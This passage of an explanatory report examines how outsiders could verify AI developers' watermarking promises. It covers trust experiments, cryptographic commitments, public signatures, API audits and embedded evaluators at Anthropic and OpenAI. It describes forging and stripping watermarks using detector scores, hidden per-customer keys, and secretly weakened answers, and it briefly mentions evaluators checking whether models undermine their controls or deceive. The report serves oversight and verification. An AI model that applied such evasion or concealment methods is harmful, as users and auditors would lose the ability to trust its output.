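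The trust lost through secrecy is the difference between the "late admission" and "new mark" groups. Both hear from the company in week 5 and will have marked text from then on, but only the "late admission" group learns that the company had been hiding the mark. Comparing "exposure" with "late admission" would show whether it matters who reveals the secret, as it did in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. Comparing "open from the start" with "continued secrecy" would show how much trust an announcement loses relative to a secret that is never revealed.

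The main outcome should be a behavior. At the end of week 8, each participant could choose between three free months of the same chatbot and three free months of an equally good one from another company. Anyone who dropped out after the week 5 news would count as having left. Excluding them would remove the angriest users from the results and make the company look more trusted than it was.

People in the stealth persuasion experiment became less willing to continue but did not report less trust, so researchers should measure trust separately from willingness to continue. Schilke and Reimann define trust as willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another's actions. A practical measure would therefore be whether participants let the chatbot read their email, alongside a questionnaire before and after the disclosure. Participants' payment should not depend on how much they use the chatbot.

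The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose 80% of one group keep the chatbot and 75% of another do. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between proportions p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. That comes to about 1,090 per group, or 5,450 in all, compared with 3,160 in the stealth persuasion experiment. Finding a two-point difference would take more than six times as many. Repeating the whole design with a mark that carried an account number would double the total, but it would test whether users object to secrecy itself or mainly to being identifiable.

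Researchers should check whether people understood the notice right after they read it, rather than rely on memory. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 150 of the 509 people who saw no AI label later said they had seen one. Sorting participants by what they remembered would put many of them in the wrong group, so researchers should compare the groups as originally assigned.

Participants would have to agree beforehand that the chatbot might have undisclosed features, and this warning could soften their reaction. An invented company also has no reputation to lose, so the results might underestimate the effect on Anthropic or OpenAI. The group with unmarked text could not be in the European Union, where the law now requires a mark.

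A developer with an announced watermark could run a smaller test on its real customers without deceiving anyone. Many people who use Claude have probably never opened the support page about its watermark. Anthropic could show a short notice inside the product to a randomly chosen half of its subscribers, wait three months before showing it to the rest, and publish the cancellation rates of both halves. This would show how many customers a company loses by making sure they know about the watermark, though it would not measure the damage from the exposure of a secret one.

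## How could outsiders check a developer's promises about marking?

A developer's promise about a watermark is a verifiable commitment if outsiders can check whether the developer has kept it. Anyone can check Anthropic's promise that Claude's text contains no hidden characters. Its promise that the watermark carries no identifying information is much harder to check, because that depends on keys only Anthropic can see. A developer can use cryptography to commit to a particular key, but ruling out a second, secret key would take an auditor inside the company or special hardware.

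### What would settle each promise

Nemecek and colleagues sorted companies' and users' claims about text watermarks by the evidence needed to settle them. Outsiders can check some claims with public tools. Others require the developer to supply material or access, and a few would need an independent body to inspect the developer's systems.

| Anthropic's promise | What would settle it | Who can do this now |
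|---|---|---|
| No hidden characters and no extra tokens | Listing the characters in an answer and counting its tokens | Anyone |
| No practical effect on quality | Comparing Claude's answers to the same prompts with the watermark on and off | Only Anthropic |
| The mark survives light editing but not a complete rewrite | Running a standard set of edits through Claude's own detector | Anthropic, and perhaps organisations with access to the detector |
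| No identifying information | Inspecting how many keys exist and how Anthropic assigns them | Nobody outside Anthropic |

The promise in the first row is the only one that outsiders can test on Claude itself without help. Customers can also repeat the check on any text before sending it to a client, so they don't have to assume that Anthropic treats them like everyone else.

The promise about quality is different. Nemecek and colleagues tested the published method on open models, but stress that evidence about a method doesn't settle questions about a company's own version of it. They think much of the August dispute came from people confusing these two kinds of evidence.

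### Why the promise about identity is hardest to check

Anthropic says the mark can't be traced to a person, but outsiders may not be able to check this from the text, because a method of tracing people need not leave any sign there. A developer could use a separate key for each customer without adding anything to an answer. Even a mark that encodes an account number can leave the frequency of every word unchanged.

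Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PURA*, show how. The software lays the possible next words along a line from 0 to 1, gives each word a stretch as long as its probability, and picks the word at a point u that depends on the key. Suppose "pineapple" has a probability of 45%, "bananas" 35% and "papaya" 20%. If u is 0.2, the software writes "pineapple". To hide part of a message, it moves the point by a distance Δ, and starts again from 0 if it passes 1:

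u′ = (u + Δ) mod 1

If Δ is 0.5, the point moves to 0.7 and the software writes "bananas". Since u is equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, the shifted point u′ is too, so each word keeps its original probability. Guo and colleagues hid 36 bits in 200 tokens this way and recovered the whole message 91.7% of the time.

Customers who compared accounts might notice that their keys differed, as with green lists. They would not notice if the watermark were undetectable or if the company reserved special keys for a few people outside their group.

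A leaked document or a former employee could quickly disprove Anthropic's promise, but outsiders could not prove it by testing, however many tests came back clean. Even proof would not hold permanently, because a company with one key could start issuing separate ones at any time.

### What a published hash can prove

A developer can tie itself to a key without revealing it by publishing a hash. Suppose that Wordmill, the invented company that writes text, announces that it uses one key for all its customers. On 1 March it publishes

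C = H(K ‖ S ‖ r)

Here K is the key, S is the list of settings, and r is a random number that stops outsiders from guessing the contents by trial and error. The symbol ‖ means joining values together, and H is a hash function. Nobody can feasibly work back from C to the key, or find a different key that gives the same C.

In June an auditor visits Wordmill, sees K, S and r, and calculates their hash. It matches C, so Wordmill had chosen this key and these settings by 1 March. The auditor then runs the detector with this key on recent answers and finds the mark, which confirms that Wordmill is using the key.

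But Wordmill has a million customers, and it gives 50 journalists a second key. The hash still matches, because it covers only the key that Wordmill chose to include. If the auditor tests text from 1,000 customers chosen at random, the chance of missing all 50 journalists is

(1 − 50/1,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 95%

Wordmill could make discovery even less likely by having half the words in the journalists' text follow the announced key and half follow the secret one. That text would still carry the announced mark, but more faintly. An auditor could look for text with a weaker signal than the settings predict, but would need long enough passages from the right accounts.

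More elaborate versions of the same idea can prove that a detector gave an honest result. In *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the developer publishes a signed record before it starts marking. In this record, the developer commits to a key and a statistical test, and specifies which outputs it promises to mark. An organisation checking a document disguises each word and its context before sending them to the developer. The developer applies its key and returns the results with a proof that it used the key in the record. The organisation then removes the disguise and calculates the score itself.

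The developer can refuse to answer, but it can't give a wrong answer without being detected, and it never sees the document. This would help a student accused of using AI, because an independent reviewer could later reconstruct the result from the essay and the saved exchange. In tests, the system detected 99.4% of marked 200-token passages and wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked texts.

*PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. The developer proves that it ran the detector correctly on a given text while keeping the key secret. Luan and colleagues built their method for green lists, and *PVMark* also works with SynthID-Text.

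Neither system can show that a developer has no other key. Luan and colleagues also point out that a positive result is good evidence of origin only if the developer uses the declared key nowhere else. Someone still has to sample a developer's outputs to learn whether it marks everything it says it marks.

### Watermarks that anyone can check

Outsiders can check for a publicly detectable watermark without asking the developer. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to hide a digital signature in the text. The developer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which doesn't let them make new signatures.

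The software writes the signature into the text one digit at a time. It drafts a few words, hashes them, and keeps them only if the hash begins with the next digit of the signature; otherwise it drafts again. If the digits are binary, each one takes two attempts on average. The model still generates all the words, so a reader doesn't notice the signature.

The public should be able to check such a mark without being able to make one. If a company published the key to its green lists, anyone could detect the mark, but anyone could also write a text that carried it. *DHMark* (2026) therefore separates public detection, where anyone can run the test, from public verifiability, where anyone can run the test but the developer controls who can create a valid mark. Only public verifiability would protect a person from a forged essay that appeared to come from Claude.

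A public signature would also give customers some evidence about whether the mark identifies them. If everyone's text can be verified with the same public key, the company isn't using a different signing key for each customer in the announced mark. It could still have added a second, secret mark.

These designs aren't yet a practical replacement for SynthID-Text. Luan and colleagues note that signatures often need hundreds of tokens, which is too long for a short summary or a few lines of code. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) add in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* that Fairoze and colleagues' detector works only if a whole stretch of text remains unedited. They conclude that no cryptographic design is yet fast, robust and publicly checkable at once.

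### How open a detector can safely be

Anyone can use Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* to read a picture's signed metadata, and the file never leaves the user's device. However, the text detector is still open only to approved organisations.

Even with a detector that returns only yes or no, approved researchers could measure how often it flags human writing, including writing that Claude has lightly edited, which no developer has reported. To show with 95% confidence that a detector wrongly flags fewer than one human text in 10,000, a researcher would have to test about 30,000 human texts without a false alarm.

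A detector that reports a score would show more, such as how quickly the signal weakens as people edit a text. Nemecek and colleagues want developers to release such a detector. But scores also help people tamper with marks, and Milis and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Maryland, measured how much.

Researchers tried to remove marks from text and to forge them on human writing, with different amounts of help from a detector. Forgery succeeded at most about 1% of the time when the detector gave only a yes-or-no answer, hardly better than with no detector, but up to 79% of the time when it gave a score for every word. A score for the whole text was almost as useful to a forger as scores for single words. Access to a detector was less of a concern for removal, because rewriting the text removed the mark from 70% to 95% of samples without one, and a yes-or-no answer raised that by only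 4 to 11 percentage points.

Forgery should count for more than removal in deciding how open a detector should be, because a forged mark can get an innocent person accused, while removing a mark lets someone escape notice. The evidence therefore supports giving the public a yes-or-no answer and limiting scores to researchers who agree to conditions. This is compatible with Nemecek and colleagues' requirement, since they accept that a developer could give scores only to accredited parties.

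Milis and colleagues also propose splitting the watermark between two keys, with about half the words following each. The developer publishes one key and keeps the other. A forger who relies on the public detector strengthens only the public half of the signal, so the developer can look for a difference between the two scores:

T = S(public) − S(private)

In genuine text, T should average zero. This check caught most of the crude forgeries, but up to 45% of the texts passed when a forger with full access to the public scores deliberately kept the difference small. Splitting the key also makes outsiders depend on the developer for the private half, which they can't inspect.

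People who hold a detector pose a separate risk. Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026), in *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models*, warn that someone could scan a person's public posts to learn which subjects that person uses AI for. They designed detection keys that work only on certain kinds of text. A conference could give each area chair, who oversees the papers in one research area, a key that detects marks only in those papers. Such keys protect users from prying key holders, but they would also hinder a researcher checking a developer's marking as a whole.

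### Checking that nobody has altered the answers

A promise not to secretly weaken answers needs different tests, because an invisible safeguard has no key or detector. One test is to compare answers from a company's API with those from a reference copy of the model it claims to run.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes such a comparison. In simplified form, a tester gets one answer to a prompt from the API and 99 from the reference copy, scores all 100 on the same scale, and notes where the API's answer ranks. If the models are identical, the API's answer is equally likely to take any rank. If its answers keep ranking near the same end over many prompts, the API is probably running something other than the reference model.

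Honest companies can run the same model in slightly different ways, so a test must not mistake these differences for cheating. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that met its standard for false alarms on all 26 honest services tried. With a few hundred requests that cost cents, the test could detect a company that secretly answered 10% of requests with another model.

That is impressive, but Fable 5's hidden safeguard affected an estimated 0.03% of traffic. A tester who sent 300 ordinary requests would have about a 9% chance of triggering such a safeguard. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 10,000 requests, and one weakened answer among 10,000 would not stand out from normal variation. The tester could instead ask only about training language models, but a dishonest company might recognise the test and send those requests to the unaltered model. The rank-based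 test therefore aims to use prompts that look like ordinary traffic, but these are the least likely to trigger a narrow safeguard.

The tester also needs a full copy of the promised model. People can download Llama, but only Anthropic has a full copy of Claude. An outsider could compare Claude's answers across months or accounts, and might find a change without knowing which version was the promised one.

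Attested computation could provide stronger evidence. It uses a processor containing a signing key installed by the manufacturer. When a program starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash. A customer's software can check the signature, compare the hash with one the developer has published, and send the request only if the hashes match. If the hash covers the model's weights and all the surrounding software, the customer knows exactly which system will answer.

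This would prove that the developer is running the published version, but not that the published version is harmless. The signature would be just as valid if the program contained a classifier and a steering vector. Somebody trustworthy would have to read the program initially and after each update. Customers would also have to trust the chip's protections against the developer, which has physical possession of the machines.

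Attestation could still help the 50 journalists in the Wordmill example, whom a random sample would probably miss. Suppose an auditor confirmed that the program contained one watermark key and never used account details to choose or alter the mark. Each journalist could then check that this program had produced their text.

Until outsiders can verify a company's pledge not to alter answers in secret, Forethought proposes relying partly on employees to report violations. Forethought admits that this protection is rather weak and expects independent verification to replace it. A company could secretly alter answers for a single person, so few employees might ever see the change.

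### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, some outsiders gained internal access to the leading AI companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

METR had already examined non-public material at Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's account of the risk that its models might automate AI research, and expected the company to revise the published version to reflect that review. This is a good sign for other promises, since a company may correct a public statement after an outsider has seen the evidence behind it.

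The redactions are more worrying. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement without seeing that evidence.

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). They can publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays. The agreements were narrower than many people had expected. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI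 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but agreed that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise.

No assessor in the published descriptions has the job of checking watermarks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI's summary of the programme also mentions safeguards, and an assessor examining those might notice a hidden watermark, but how a company assigns its watermark keys has little to do with any of these subjects.

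The method would suit watermarks well, however. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators start from a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or disprove them. To check a specific claim such as "Nothing in the key identifies a customer", an evaluator could list every key in the company's secure storage, read the code that selects one to confirm that it ignores account details, and test a sample of recent text. Interviews with the engineers might reveal a system missing from the records.

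An auditor could also publish the conclusion easily, because reporting that a company uses one key for everyone reveals nothing about the key itself. The company would therefore have little reason to redact it. If the company refused to open its key storage, a watermark evaluator would benefit from the right that Apollo Research obtained from OpenAI to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. The evaluator could then tell the public what it had not been allowed to see.

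### Five requirements and who could meet them

Nemecek and colleagues end with five requirements, and a developer could meet two of them alone.

| Requirement | Who could meet it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Matching answers with and without the mark, and a detector that gives scores | The developer | Public scores help forgers |
| Disclosure of the watermark's settings | The developer | Mainly the company's reluctance |
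| Independent audits of keys and detectors | An accredited auditor, with access from the developer | Nobody accredits auditors for this work |
| A shared test procedure | A standards body such as NIST, or the European Commission | Existing guidance is too general |
| Detectors that work together | The companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice | Each company has its own method and keys |

Releasing matching answers would cost Anthropic little. Nemecek and colleagues' experiment used 1,500 prose answers and 10,920 programs for each model. If these averaged 500 tokens each, repeating the experiment on Claude would take about 6.2 million tokens, or $155 at an assumed price of $25 per million. Anthropic would need to turn the watermark off for some answers but would not have to build anything new.

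Security is a more serious objection, because pairs of marked and unmarked answers could help someone work out how the marking key behaves. Anthropic could produce the pairs with a separate test key. This would protect the real key but miss any fault specific to it, such as happening to favor a poor continuation after some common piece of code.

Disclosing the settings is safer because they reveal nothing about the key. Users would learn how much of their code is marked, and regulators would learn whether a company had quietly stopped marking the material where marks are hardest to detect.

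An audit adds a risk, because each person who can see a key could leak it. Auditors could reduce this risk by inspecting the key on the company's own machines and taking away only their notes. Banks and other institutions already undergo audits of how they manage their secret keys, so the risk is a better argument for careful procedures than for having no audit. Nemecek and colleagues also want people to be able to dispute a detector's result without depending on the company that runs it.

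A shared test procedure would stop companies from choosing whichever test gives them the best results. Current tests use different passage lengths, edits and error rates, so a watermark could pass one and fail another. Nemecek and colleagues want separate results for each language and type of content, because a mark that works in English prose may be harder to detect in other languages or kinds of content. The AI Act allows the European Commission to impose common rules if the voluntary Code proves inadequate, so the Commission has some power to require shared testing.

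Making detectors work together creates a privacy problem. A teacher who checked one essay against ten companies' detectors might have to send it to all ten. The disguised queries in Luan and colleagues' system would avoid this, but each company would have to support them. The system also doesn't yet cover SynthID-Text.

Audits are the most expensive of the five, but probably affordable. If two people could audit one of the Code's roughly 190 signatories in a month, auditing all of them once a year would take about 32 people working full-time. The auditors could start with the few companies whose models generate most of the text.
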